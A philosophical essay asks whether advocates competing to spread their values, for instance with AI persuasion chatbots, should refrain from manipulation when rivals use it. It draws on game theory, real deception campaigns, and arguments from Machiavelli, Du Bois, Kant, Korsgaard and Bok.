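# Whether to refrain from manipulation when rival advocates of other values do not

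## When honest persuasion becomes a collective action problem

People who care how society develops usually try to win others over to their values. Churches, political parties and campaigning charities do this with evidence and argument, with deceit, or often with a mixture. If manipulation works better than argument, a group that prefers to be honest may lose public support to dishonest rivals whose values it thinks are wrong.

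Suppose two factions are competing to win people over to their values. One wants law and policy to count an animal's suffering as heavily as the same suffering in a person, and the other wants human interests to come first. Most of the public is undecided. Each faction can use AI persuaders, which are chatbots that argue its case with any number of people at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that such chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled human advocates. Each faction can restrict its persuaders to accurate evidence and sound argument, or let them use whatever persuades people. The commercial incentive to develop such tools is already large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that perhaps ten billion dollars a year is spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising.

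The animal advocates practise unilateral restraint if they keep to honest persuasion while at least one rival manipulates. The alternative is matching, which means manipulating because a rival does. A collective action problem arises if each faction does better by manipulating, regardless of what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither manipulated. Whether their contest is a collective action problem depends on what the factions want besides winning.

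### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family has trouble with some familiar tactic. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason completely if it worked as people imagine, but targets of guilt trips and flattery still deliberate. Some theorists therefore define manipulation as influence that people do not and could not easily notice. That definition covers much online persuasion but excludes nagging, which is obvious to its target. On trickery accounts, the manipulator induces a false belief, attention to something irrelevant, or an emotion that does not suit the situation. Pressure accounts place manipulation between persuasion and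 coercion, as when a doctor lets a hesitant patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug.

Manipulation here means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, the two forms that matter most in a contest over public opinion. Influence can be manipulative even if every statement made is true. Social pressure counts as manipulation when it moves people without giving them a reason to think the claim is correct. Honest persuasion uses accurate evidence and arguments that the audience can check and that would be less convincing if the claim were false.

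The last condition is important, and it has a counterpart in the philosophical literature. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it moves the target. Suppose the animal advocates claim that a certain type of cage causes hens chronic pain. If veterinary studies turned out to show no pain, a case built on them would weaken, but a staged video would be just as effective.

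Emotional appeals are a hard case because honest people make them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking are not obviously manipulative even when viewers learn nothing new from them, and people who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how something would feel. A rule against emotion would forbid much ordinary moral argument. A better test, from Robert Noggle's early account, is whether the feeling fits the facts. Footage of a typical slaughterhouse may distress viewers in proportion to what happens there. But if footage comes from the worst plant in the country and the narrator presents it as normal, the distress rests on a false belief.

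Selective truth is harder to judge because no single statement need be false. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and it counts as manipulation on the definition above. Yet every advocate has to select which truths to present and how to frame them. Even a food label steers shoppers towards thinking about health rather than taste, and a surgeon must describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, although patients are more likely to accept it when given the survival figure. Some defenders of such framing argue that because no presentation is neutral, choosing a favourable one cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia's entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. A workable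 test for selection is whether the audience would still find the case persuasive after learning what the advocate left out. Much of existing politics would fail this test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* observes that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so the honest contest that restraint is meant to preserve is partly an ideal.

An AI persuader that discusses farm economics with a farmer and animal cognition with a biologist may be doing nothing worse than a good teacher who picks the argument that will reach a particular student. The difficulty with personalisation lies in how the system chooses. The encyclopedia's entry describes an algorithm that tries out many kinds of content and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. This process could easily settle on techniques that would count as manipulation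 if a person had picked them, even though no one intended to manipulate. Some philosophers conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate, because manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk instead holds that influence is manipulative when it is used with disregard for whether the method reveals reasons to the target. His approach suits AI persuaders better, because a faction that rewards its system purely for conversions has shown that disregard. The definition used here also covers the case, because it depends on how the influence works rather than on intent. Personalisation also makes persuasion harder to check, because critics cannot easily answer a case that each listener hears privately in a different form, and nobody notices if two listeners hear contradictory promises.

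These cases leave many others hard to classify, and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no clear boundary at all. The factions can still decide whether to refrain from it, because fabricated footage is different enough from an open summary of the veterinary evidence.

### Why the outcome could last

A party that loses an election to a dishonest campaign can usually try again. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that the truth will come out in the end and that people with enough time, information and intelligence will settle on much the same values whichever side wins early on. Their essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go.

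Today's broad agreement is weak evidence of shared values, they argue, because people agree mainly on goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Technology that lets people pursue their final aims much more exactly would expose the differences. A cure for malaria serves both pleasure and the satisfaction of preferences, but a life arranged to maximise one might look quite unlike a life arranged to maximise the other. Social pressure also makes agreement look deeper than it is. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

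MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that better advice from AI would settle some disputes by removing factual and reasoning errors, but they do not expect it to settle most of the deep ones. If there are no objective moral facts, people who reflect from different starting points, by methods of their own choosing, have no reason to reach the same conclusions. If there are such facts, the correct view may seem so alien to most people that they decline to act on it. People may also restrict the advice they seek, as politicians do when they choose advisers who already share their outlook.

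If reflection does not reliably lead people to the same values, the values that spread best may prevail. MacAskill and Moorhouse list as one obstacle to a good future the possibility that mistaken beliefs will have greater "memetic power", or capacity to spread, than correct ones. Some ideas might even take hold of nearly everyone who considers them and then discourage further change. Their point concerns factual and other non-moral beliefs, but it also matters for a contest of values, because people choose between moral causes partly on the basis of factual beliefs, such as whether hens feel pain. They add that a democratic procedure can reward people for voting to show loyalty to a group, so even a free vote may not reflect the better reasons.

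Lock-in, the point after which the values in control can no longer be changed, would make such a result permanent. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do intellectual work across the board) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue it for at least millions of years, plausibly trillions. This claim gives little indication of how likely that is. MacAskill comes closer to a forecast in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. A substantial part of how well the future goes may therefore be settled within a lifetime. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes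 one mechanism, which is that people may become able to edit their own preferences, so a zealot could choose never to doubt again.

A less drastic kind of persistence needs no such technology. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models two elites with opposite aims who alternate in power and can pay to shift public opinion before a majority decides policy. An evenly divided public is cheap for the governing elite to move, but equally cheap for its rival to move back later. Each elite therefore has some reason to push opinion into "semi-lock" regions, where reversing the shift would be costly for the opponent. The model is purely theoretical and does not specify whether the elites persuade honestly. It suggests that cheap persuasion need not lead to endless reversals, and that a temporary advantage may be very valuable to the side that holds it.

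### The contest as a game

An example with made-up numbers shows how two factions can both end up manipulating when neither wants that result. Each faction's payoff is its share of 100 supporters, minus 5 for each faction that manipulates. The 5 represents damage to the public's judgement, which hurts both factions no matter which one causes it.

If both factions are honest, they split the public evenly and get 50 each. If only one manipulates, it wins 60 supporters and its honest rival keeps 40, but the damage from manipulation takes 5 from each, leaving them with 55 and 35. If both manipulate, they split the public evenly again, but the damage doubles and each gets 40. The table lists the animal advocates' payoff first.

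| | Opponents stay honest | Opponents manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Advocates stay honest** | 50, 50 | 35, 55 |
| **Advocates manipulate** | 55, 35 | 40, 40 |

If the opponents are honest, the advocates can raise their payoff from 50 to 55 by manipulating. If the opponents manipulate, the advocates can raise theirs from 35 to 40 by doing the same. So the advocates do better by manipulating in either case, and the opponents can reason the same way. Both sides then manipulate and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had been honest.

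This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone (here 55), the reward for mutual cooperation (50), the punishment for mutual defection (40) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (35). A faction loses 5 by being honest and gains 15 when its rival is honest. Each would accept the loss to secure the other's honesty, but neither can do so in a single round with no binding agreement.

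Such a game is harsher than ordinary free-riding, as the philosopher Philip Pettit has pointed out. Someone who dodges a small tax enjoys the public park at other people's expense, but the taxpayers still have their park. What Pettit calls a foul-dealer leaves those who cooperate worse off than if everyone had defected. His model case is disarmament in a lawless world, where the one party that keeps its weapons can subjugate the rest. An honest faction facing a manipulator is in the same position as the disarmed parties, since it gets 35 but would have got 40 if both sides had manipulated. According to the encyclopedia's entry, such dilemmas often arise among competitors for whom cooperating means giving up an unfair advantage.

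Companies that supply persuasion technology can face the same payoffs. In a scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI systems, two AI platforms must decide whether to restrict mass-targeted persuasion and manipulative nudging. If only one restricts them, it loses business, while its competitor captures the lucrative clients and takes over the harmful uses. If neither does, both face scandals and heavy regulation, which they like less than mutual restriction. The scenario stipulates these payoffs, so it is not evidence that real platforms face them, but it gives a plausible account of how they might.

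A small change in the payoffs makes the game much more hopeful. Suppose that a debate free of manipulation gives each faction a further benefit of 8, because the public can then sort good arguments from bad ones, and that a single manipulator destroys this benefit. Mutual honesty is now worth 58 to each faction, and the other payoffs stay the same. A faction that expects its rival to be honest does best by being honest too, since it gets 58 instead of 55. If it expects manipulation, it still does best by manipulating, since it gets 40 instead of 35. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

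A faction may need considerable confidence that its rival will be honest before choosing honesty itself. Compared with manipulating, honesty gains it 3 points if the rival is honest and loses it 5 if the rival manipulates, so honesty is the better choice only when the chance of an honest rival exceeds 62.5%. A faction that considers honesty and manipulation equally likely from its rival should therefore manipulate, even though both sides like mutual honesty best. Credible information about the rival's intentions can be enough to change the outcome in this assurance game, but not in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where manipulation is the better choice even against a rival known to be honest.

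The dilemma becomes an assurance game only when the first manipulator does more harm than the second, as when a single flood of fabricated evidence is enough to make people distrust all evidence. Greater damage without that difference can make honesty the best choice whatever the rival does. If each manipulator lowered both sides' payoffs by 12, for example, a lone manipulator would get 48, less than the 50 from mutual honesty, and a faction facing a manipulator would get 28 by staying honest and 26 by matching. The outcome therefore depends on how the damage accumulates as well as its size, and no one has measured either for AI persuaders in a contest of values.

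### What the factions must have in common

A persuasion race does not by itself mean that mutual restraint would leave everyone better off, though discussions of such races often assume it does. Without the 5-point deduction, each faction cares only about its share of supporters. Two honest factions get 50 each, as do two manipulators, while a lone manipulator gets 60 and leaves its rival 40. Each faction still does better by manipulating, whatever its rival does, but mutual manipulation is now exactly as good for both as mutual honesty. The payoffs always add up to 100, so one faction can gain only what the other loses. In such a zero-sum contest, the factions have nothing to gain from a pact of mutual restraint. The public may still have excellent reasons to want one, which the factions do not share.

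The collective action problem exists only because manipulation also destroys something that both factions value. One candidate is sound public judgement. The animal advocates and their opponents both need the public to recognise epidemics and choose competent governments, and a public that has learned to distrust everything does both badly. With AI there is more to lose, because the technology that can manipulate people could also help them check facts and weigh arguments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI persuasion could undermine those uses even if misinformation fails to change anyone's views.

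Another shared interest is the chance for a faction to discover its own errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish wanting to do whatever is really best from wanting a particular thing that one believes is best and would keep pursuing even after learning otherwise. Winning over the public by tricks silences people who might have corrected the faction, but this is a loss only to a faction that wants what is really best. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would reject being guided by open-ended reflection, expect their present views to survive it, or find their more reflective selves repellent. If so, this shared interest is real but weak among existing factions.

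A more practical reason for restraint is that manipulation uses up resources, and even fanatics dislike paying for campaigns that cancel out. In Kunievsky's model, an elite wants its preferred policy and pays to move opinion, but its payoff doesn't include the quality of public judgement. Two such elites could therefore gain from a truce only by saving money. Since rivals can also waste money on honest campaigns, this is a reason to be honest, rather than just to spend less, only if manipulation makes the contest more expensive.

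The prospect of a later compromise makes losing less terrible, but it is not by itself a reason for restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one arrangement in which people with conventional values shape the Milky Way, people who want to maximize total wellbeing take the other reachable galaxies, and both get nearly everything they hoped for. But the outcome of any bargain depends heavily on how much power each side has, so unless manipulation spoils the bargaining itself, each faction still wants as many supporters as it can get beforehand.

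Even when both sides share an interest in honesty, one may refuse a pact because it expects to do better if both manipulate. Suppose the opponents are the better manipulators and would win 62 supporters if both sides manipulated. After the deduction of 10 they would have 52, more than the 50 they get from mutual honesty, so they would refuse. A faction with poor arguments might refuse too. If it would have 35 supporters after an honest debate and 50 after a dishonest one, it would prefer the dishonest debate, since the deduction still leaves it with 40. The symmetry of the original example therefore hides the possibility that the factions most worth restraining have the least to gain from a pact.

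MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even factions that expect values not to converge should not adopt the zero-sum view, on which the future will be good by their standards only if they win. They think people should act mostly on the assumption that a fair share of humanity would converge under good conditions, because an individual can do more good if that is true. If no one converges, a person who starts with a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold still secures less than a millionth of the value she would get from controlling everything. For a faction that accepts this argument, harm to public judgement is a heavy loss, since it damages the conditions under which people might come to agree. But the argument has an exception for anyone able to multiply their power enormously, and a faction with a large lead in AI persuasion might believe that it qualifies.

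People who accept that the problem is real have proposed five answers:

- A faction can manipulate in return, on the ground that restraint against a manipulator only lowers its payoff from 40 to 35.
- It can refrain whatever its rivals do, because it holds that manipulation is wrong or that the payoffs leave out much of what honesty is worth.
- It can practise reciprocity, keeping to honest persuasion only while its rivals also do.
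- It can help to protect the audience with defensive tools, meaning technology and practices that help people to notice, resist or correct manipulation, so that a manipulator wins fewer than ten extra supporters.
- It can join its rivals in seeking an enforceable ban, with penalties large enough to make manipulation a losing choice for everyone.

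## The case for answering manipulation in kind

*In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, quotes at length an activist it calls Andrew Cord. In February 2014 Alexander had criticised an article that used bad arithmetic to make false accusations of rape look rarer than they are. Cord, who shared the article's politics, objected to the criticism more than to the arithmetic. He compared politics to a war for survival, in which each side uses every weapon it has because it assumes that the enemy will do the same. He wrote that his own choice of weapons had "zero impact on whether or not those weapons are used against me". He thought that people who believed otherwise were relying on either a vague and invalid Kantian morality or an "honor among foes" that did not exist.

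His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The stakes are very high.
2. Manipulation wins support that honest persuasion would not.
3. Rivals will manipulate whatever we do.
4. Restraint therefore changes nothing except who wins.

If all this is true, honesty looks self-indulgent. Suppose the animal advocates lose because they refused to use a staged video. They keep their integrity, but the animals, who had no say, suffer for it. In Jeff Kaufman's *Lying for the Cause* (2014), a short dialogue on this dispute, the activist complains that his ally writes thousands of words on the minutiae of statistics while a corrupt system goes on hurting people.

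### Testing the premises

High stakes help the argument most when there will be no later round. Alexander concedes this in *In favor of niceness, community, and civilisation*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay. He thinks defecting is usually a good short-term strategy and a bad long-term one. But he says it might be right for a faction if there will be no long term unless that faction solves its immediate problem, though he is not sure it would be good for the world. A contest that ends in lock-in fits this description, because the winners no longer need anyone's trust.

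However, high stakes also make being wrong more harmful. If the animal advocates have overestimated how much fish suffer, a permanent victory makes that mistake permanent.

In the LessWrong discussion, the game theorist James Miller argued that a speaker who is free to lie has far more options than one who must tell the truth, and so should expect to do better by lying at least occasionally, unless people notice and punish it. This is correct for a single message to an audience that trusts the speaker. The argument is weaker over many messages, because an audience that learns that a faction lies when convenient will discount its true statements as well. Another commenter doubted that audiences learn this, arguing that nobody keeps track of who has lied in public debates and that a liar can produce fifty new falsehoods while an opponent refutes one.

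One case of answering manipulation in kind shows how hard it is to tell whether the manipulation worked. Pulse Uganda's *2nd effort at social media fakery is uncovered in Alabama race*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a secret campaign in the state's 2017 Senate election. Progressive Democrats created a Facebook page called Dry Alabama and posed as Baptist teetotallers who supported the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. They hoped the prospect of a ban on alcohol would put off moderate, business-minded Republicans. Matt Osborne, an activist who worked on the project, said Democrats who gave up such tricks would be "fighting with one hand tied behind your back", and that they had a moral imperative to do whatever it takes.

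The campaign cost $100,000, and Osborne said that its posts received 4.6 million views in two weeks. Moore's Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, won by about 22,000 votes out of more than 1.3 million. The margin was so narrow that no one can rule out that the deception mattered, but the whole race cost at least $51 million and other groups were campaigning on both sides. Elizabeth BeShears, a Republican whom Osborne described as the perfect target, saw one of the advertisements and voted for Jones, but she said that she had already rejected Moore out of disgust and that few voters were still undecided by then. The number of views is therefore weak evidence of how many votes the page changed. Controlled comparisons of honest and dishonest persuasion give better evidence of how much an advocate loses by staying honest.

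Cord's third premise combines a forecast that rivals will manipulate with a claim that nothing we do affects whether they will. Kaufman considers the second claim the core of the disagreement and suspects that the truth lies between the two sides. In a single decisive contest, though, the forecast alone is enough for the argument. In the game described earlier, if the opponents have already launched their campaign, the advocates do better by manipulating too, even if their honesty might have influenced someone in another year.

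The forecast is often a guess. Osborne believed that Republicans were using similar tricks, but according to the Times report, such operations are usually well hidden and hard to detect without an insider's help, so no one can easily say how common they are. Secrecy makes manipulation attractive, but it also makes it easy for each side to imagine that the other is doing it.

The last step fails as a general rule, because manipulation damages public judgement as well as redistributing supporters. If a second manipulator adds enough damage, a faction does worse by matching a rival's manipulation than by staying honest, even if the rival is certain to manipulate. Cord therefore needs to show that his side would gain more from the support it wins back than it would lose from the added damage, and he cannot show that just by establishing that rivals will cheat.

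### Machiavelli and Du Bois

Niccolò Machiavelli gave rulers similar advice in *The Prince*, about five hundred years before Cord's argument. In chapter 15 he observes that people live very differently from how they ought to, so a man who tries to be good in everything comes to ruin among so many who are not. A prince who wants to survive must learn how to do wrong, and do it or refrain as necessity requires. In chapter 18 Machiavelli applies this to promises, arguing that because people are bad and will not keep their promises to the prince, he is not bound to keep his to them. He adds that this would not hold if everyone were good, so the rule is to match how others behave and is not a general licence to deceive.

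Within a few sentences, Machiavelli goes beyond that limit and advises princes to deceive gullible people as well as faithless ones. He writes in the same chapter that a prince will never lack legitimate reasons for breaking his word and must disguise what he is doing. His main example is Pope Alexander VI, who deceived people constantly and always found someone willing to believe him. Alexander's victims trusted him, and Machiavelli does not claim that they had tried to trick him first.

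Chapter 18 also offers more defensive advice, that a prince should imitate the lion to frighten wolves and the fox to discover snares. Someone can recognise a trap without setting one, so the animal advocates could study manipulation to expose it. *Machiavelli on Truth*, a university course text, notes that some scholars read the whole book as mockery of princes, or as bad advice meant to ruin them. On either reading, the argument about faithless rivals has to be judged on its own merits.

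W. E. B. Du Bois is easier to mistake for an ally of Cord. In an address to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, published as *Criteria of Negro Art* (1926), he declared that all art is propaganda and that he cared nothing for art that was not. He objected to propaganda "confined to one side while the other is stripped and silent". White publishers wanted Black characters who were clowns or loyal servants. He described a magazine that rejected a young writer's story about Black people, then accepted it after the writer changed the characters' colour and the setting and resubmitted it under another name.

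Du Bois used "propaganda" to mean art that advocates a cause, and he claimed for Black artists the same right to it that white artists already had. He did not claim a right to deceive, and he said the artist's freedom is "bounded by Truth and Justice". He complained that the white public demanded a distorted picture of other races, but he also criticised Black readers who had reacted to years of insult by denying that their community had a worst side. He told his audience, "We can afford the Truth," and said that white people at that time could not.

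Even this was too much advocacy for his contemporary Alain Locke, who, according to the National Humanities Center, argued that propaganda "perpetuates the position of group inferiority". But Du Bois has the stronger argument here, because a faction that stays quiet while its rivals campaign is no more honest than one that argues back. His essay supports answering propaganda with equally vigorous advocacy, but it doesn't support lying in response to lies.

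### Self-defence, deterrence and pre-emption

People who defend matching often move between three justifications that need different facts to be true.

Matching as self-defence means using manipulation to win back support that a rival is currently taking through manipulation. For example, if opponents flood the country with fabricated footage of happy hens, the advocates answer with fabricated footage of miserable ones. This version does not depend on whether the opponents will change their behaviour. It does require evidence that they are manipulating, a proportionate response, and a commitment to stop when they stop. Dry Alabama met these conditions poorly. Osborne had a belief about Republicans in general rather than evidence about these opponents, and the other secret Democratic project in the same election copied its tactics from Russia's 2016 interference, which Moore's supporters had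 not carried out.

Deterrence, by contrast, is meant to make rivals stop by showing them that manipulation will bring retaliation. It cannot work in secret. Nobody in Moore's party could have been deterred by a page they thought real teetotallers had made. More awkwardly for Cord, deterrence works only if our choice of weapons affects our enemies' choice, and he assumes it does not. He can defend matching as a way to win a war that will be dirty in any case, or as a way to make the war cleaner, but he cannot consistently do both.

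One commenter on LessWrong suggested that a group could often deter rivals by signalling that it was willing to play dirty, without ever doing so. Others replied that someone may read the threats and act on them, or quote them as proof that the group cannot be trusted. Such threats harm an advocate who depends on being believed more than they harm an army, which does not rely on its enemy's trust. Answering manipulation in kind to deter it is also a form of reciprocity, but how well reciprocity has worked in repeated contests is a separate question.

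Pre-emption means manipulating first because rivals might. Cord's war metaphor leads to pre-emption, since his combatants use every weapon because they assume the enemy will. In the assurance game described earlier, if two factions each saw a 40% chance that the other would manipulate, both would manipulate, even though both prefer mutual honesty to any other outcome. Each would then take the other's manipulation as proof that it had been right.

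A defender can reply that waiting for proof is too risky if the first successful campaign decides the outcome permanently. AI persuaders make this more plausible, because a faction could use them to reach millions of people before its rivals worked out what was happening. This is the most serious argument for pre-emption. But every faction can make it at any time before the outcome is locked in, including factions that would otherwise have stayed honest, and any faction that acts on it increases the threat to the others. If factions manipulated only in self-defence, two honest factions would have no reason to manipulate each other.

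### Objections and replies

Alexander objects that Cord's principle permits far too much. If lying is justified whenever it protects society from something harmful, Alexander, who thinks mud-slinging and falsehood harm society, would be justified in spreading malicious lies to destroy Cord's reputation. He says he won't, but he doesn't see how Cord could complain if he did. The principle could also justify violence, since killing a few unusually charismatic racist politicians might badly set back their movement. Cord can't appeal to the social contract against murder, because he has already dismissed the idea that restraint on one side earns restraint on the other. Fear of the police would deter such killings only until someone thought of a way to avoid being caught.

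A defender could say that people may respond only with the methods their rival has used, so they may answer lies with lies but not with assassination. This gives up Cord's claim that one fights a war with the whole arsenal. It also allows his opponents to lie about him, since they would be answering him in kind. Alternatively, a defender could say that assassination backfires and a good lie does not. Some LessWrong commenters thought the whole dispute was like this, with both sides agreeing that consequences decide the matter but disagreeing about what the consequences are. On that view, Cord is defending a prediction rather than a principle, and he must also count the cases in which lies backfire.

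Alexander also points out that everyone believes their enemies are evil people doing evil things. A Nazi believed that he was defending Germany against a Jewish conspiracy and that his response was proportionate. The defender may answer that sincere people also misjudge ordinary self-defence, which societies still allow. But when someone claims self-defence, a court can examine the evidence afterwards. A faction that runs a secret campaign judges its own case, and if it wins permanent control, no one will be able to review its judgement.

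Alexander instead proposes choosing methods that do little damage if the person using them is wrong. As a young man he thought transgender identity was foolish, but his liberal principles led him to believe he should leave transgender people alone and be angry with those who did not. When he changed his mind, he had little to undo. A faction confident enough to manipulate an entire public has no such protection if it is wrong.

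Another objection is that answering manipulation in kind differs from real self-defence because it deceives the audience, which has attacked no one. Machiavelli's excuse does not cover this either, since it applies to people who would break their own promises. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* reports that the US military secretly spread doubt about the safety and effectiveness of China's Sinovac vaccine as payback for Beijing's attempts to blame Washington for the pandemic. One target was the public in the Philippines, which the virus had hit especially hard. Health experts told Reuters that the campaign had put innocent lives at risk. Democracy Now! quotes a senior officer who took part: "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

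The defender's best answer is that the audience will be deceived anyway, and that a second deception may pull people back towards the view they would have held if everyone had been honest. That could happen when two lies push in opposite directions on the same question, but it did not happen in the Philippines. Beijing's claims were about who was responsible for the pandemic, and doubts about a vaccine did nothing to correct them. Filipinos who heard both campaigns had two false beliefs to get rid of instead of one. Even when opposing lies leave as many people on each side as honesty would have, supporters on both sides hold their views for bad reasons.

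A faction that manipulates may also be unable to return to honest methods. One LessWrong commenter wrote that a cause that lies attracts people who believe the lies. These recruits invent more lies, which they think the first ones justify, and the movement may end up holding power without caring about its original goal. Another commenter recalled that opponents of the Tsars thought they had to be as ruthless as the Tsars, and warned against tactics that train "Stalins within our ranks". Dmitri Mehlhorn, whose organisation channelled the money for both Alabama projects, later acknowledged a concern that their tactics might make his side resemble the people it was fighting.

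Osborne answered that he hoped for a ban on such deception and would use it only until one came. This position is consistent, as is that of a company that lobbies for a pollution limit while polluting as its competitors do. The Alabama organisers also set themselves some limits, rejecting an assault rifle raffle and openly homophobic language. Yet the candidate they had helped demanded, in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, that the authorities punish such tactics to the fullest extent of the law (Jones, 2019). A faction could write stricter limits in advance, with an expiry date and an outsider who decides whether the rival has really manipulated, but it is difficult to submit a covert campaign to an outsider. The people an AI persuader has converted will also still believe what it told them after it is switched off.

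Finally, the argument treats manipulation as the only alternative to losing. A faction that refuses to lie can still use AI to put an honest persuader in front of every undecided voter, answer each objection with evidence, and publish the rival's deceptions as fast as it finds them. If the advocates in the original game spent the same money on a better honest campaign and won back more than 5 of the 10 supporters they would otherwise lose, they would do better than by matching the rival's manipulation, because they would not add to the damage. A defender of the argument will reply, correctly, that the rival can also improve its honest arguments while keeping its lies, so some disadvantage may remain. Even so, the advocates have to compare matching with the best honest campaign they could run, not with giving up, as Cord did.

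## The case for restraint whatever rivals do

Even the best honest campaign may lose to a rival that argues equally well and also lies. A faction that intends to stay honest regardless therefore needs a reason that holds even if honesty makes it lose. Several philosophers have argued that deceiving people wrongs them whatever the deception achieves. A faction may also doubt its own values enough to want the public to judge them without being manipulated, or expect manipulation to damage the faction in the long run. These arguments rest on different premises, so a faction that rejects one may still have to accept another.

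### Duty

Immanuel Kant's 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* is the best-known defence of an absolute duty not to lie. The French writer Benjamin Constant had objected that such a duty would forbid lying to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in your house. Constant thought people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied that people owe truthfulness to everyone in any statement they cannot avoid making, however much harm follows.

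Few readers accept Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer, but his reason for it bears directly on propaganda. He concedes that the lie does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. It wrongs "men in general", because the liar does what he can to make all statements less credible and so to weaken every right that depends on a contract. Since the duty not to lie is owed to people in general, one person's lies do not excuse another's.

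Constant's more lenient rule would not obviously help a faction either, because undecided voters have done nothing to lose their right to the truth. The animal advocates could appeal to his clause that no one has a right to a truth that harms others, and say that an accurate study showing that hens tolerate cages would harm the hens. But then anyone could justify deceiving anyone else by predicting that they would misuse the truth.

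The essay's argument for restraint is still incomplete, because it condemns false statements but doesn't address paltering or emotional pressure. Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) offers a version of Kantian ethics that covers more kinds of manipulation and is more believable about the murderer. She distinguishes two principles that Kant regarded as equivalent.

Kant's Formula of Universal Law forbids acting in a way that could not be a universal practice. On Korsgaard's reading, an action fails this test if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone in the same circumstances did it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails because lenders would stop believing such promises. Lying to the murderer passes because he has hidden his purpose and assumes you don't know what he is, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to people they recognised as murderers. By deceiving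 you, he has "placed himself in a morally unprotected position". *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues instead that even the Formula of Universal Law commits Kant to condemning the lie.

The Formula of Humanity is stricter. It forbids treating people merely as means, which Korsgaard takes to rule out any action the other person has no chance to agree to. To agree, a person must know what is happening and have some power over it. Nobody can accept a false promise, because a lender who sees through it and hands over the money anyway is making a gift. By this standard every lie is wrong, and so is trying to control people's reactions by anything other than an appeal to their reason. Korsgaard even includes tidying up an anecdote to get the response one wants. The principle therefore also rules out paltering and emotional pressure.

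Korsgaard proposes treating the Formula of Humanity as an ideal for ordinary life. When living up to it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the Formula of Universal Law still determines what is forbidden. She compares this to Kant's view that nations may go to war but should fight under rules that keep peace as the long-range goal.

A faction could plausibly claim this permission to deceive a rival that manipulates people. The animal advocates, for example, could pose as a client of the rival's consultants to find out who is paying for a covert campaign. But the permission does not extend to deceiving undecided voters, who have not lied to or manipulated anyone. Korsgaard says that people may resist liars because of their methods rather than their purposes, so her argument does not permit lying to people merely because their aims seem bad.

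The universal law test also gives a different result. The murderer doesn't know that you have recognised him, but voters know that they are in a campaign. If every faction lied whenever it thought its rivals were lying, voters would expect lies from all of them, and the lies would stop working. The test is less effective against techniques that work even on people who know they are being used, as constant repetition may. The objection to such techniques has to come from the Formula of Humanity, the principle that Korsgaard lets people depart from in evil circumstances.

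The animal advocates' more troubling reply is that the public is not an innocent bystander. Korsgaard accepts that people may resist force with lies when they cannot resist it with force. An advocate who believes that shoppers are paying for violence against hens might claim the right to lie to them on the hens' behalf. Her theory rules this out because the humanity it protects is the capacity for rational choice, which hens lack. The advocates will say that this assumes the point in dispute. But their opponents can make the same argument for lying to voters whose support for new animal laws would force farmers out of business. If it were permissible to lie to everyone who votes or shops the wrong way, no one would have to treat any audience honestly.

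Sissela Bok bases the duty not to lie on fairness. Her 1978 book *Lying* has separate chapters on lying to liars and lying to enemies. Robert Fullinwider paraphrases her general argument in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* (2007). In a world where people did not usually tell the truth, nobody could rely on a textbook, so nobody could learn enough to check anything for themselves. Everyone benefits from the practice of truth-telling, and a liar free-rides on it. Bok concludes that there is a strong presumption against lying, though sufficiently good reasons can override it.

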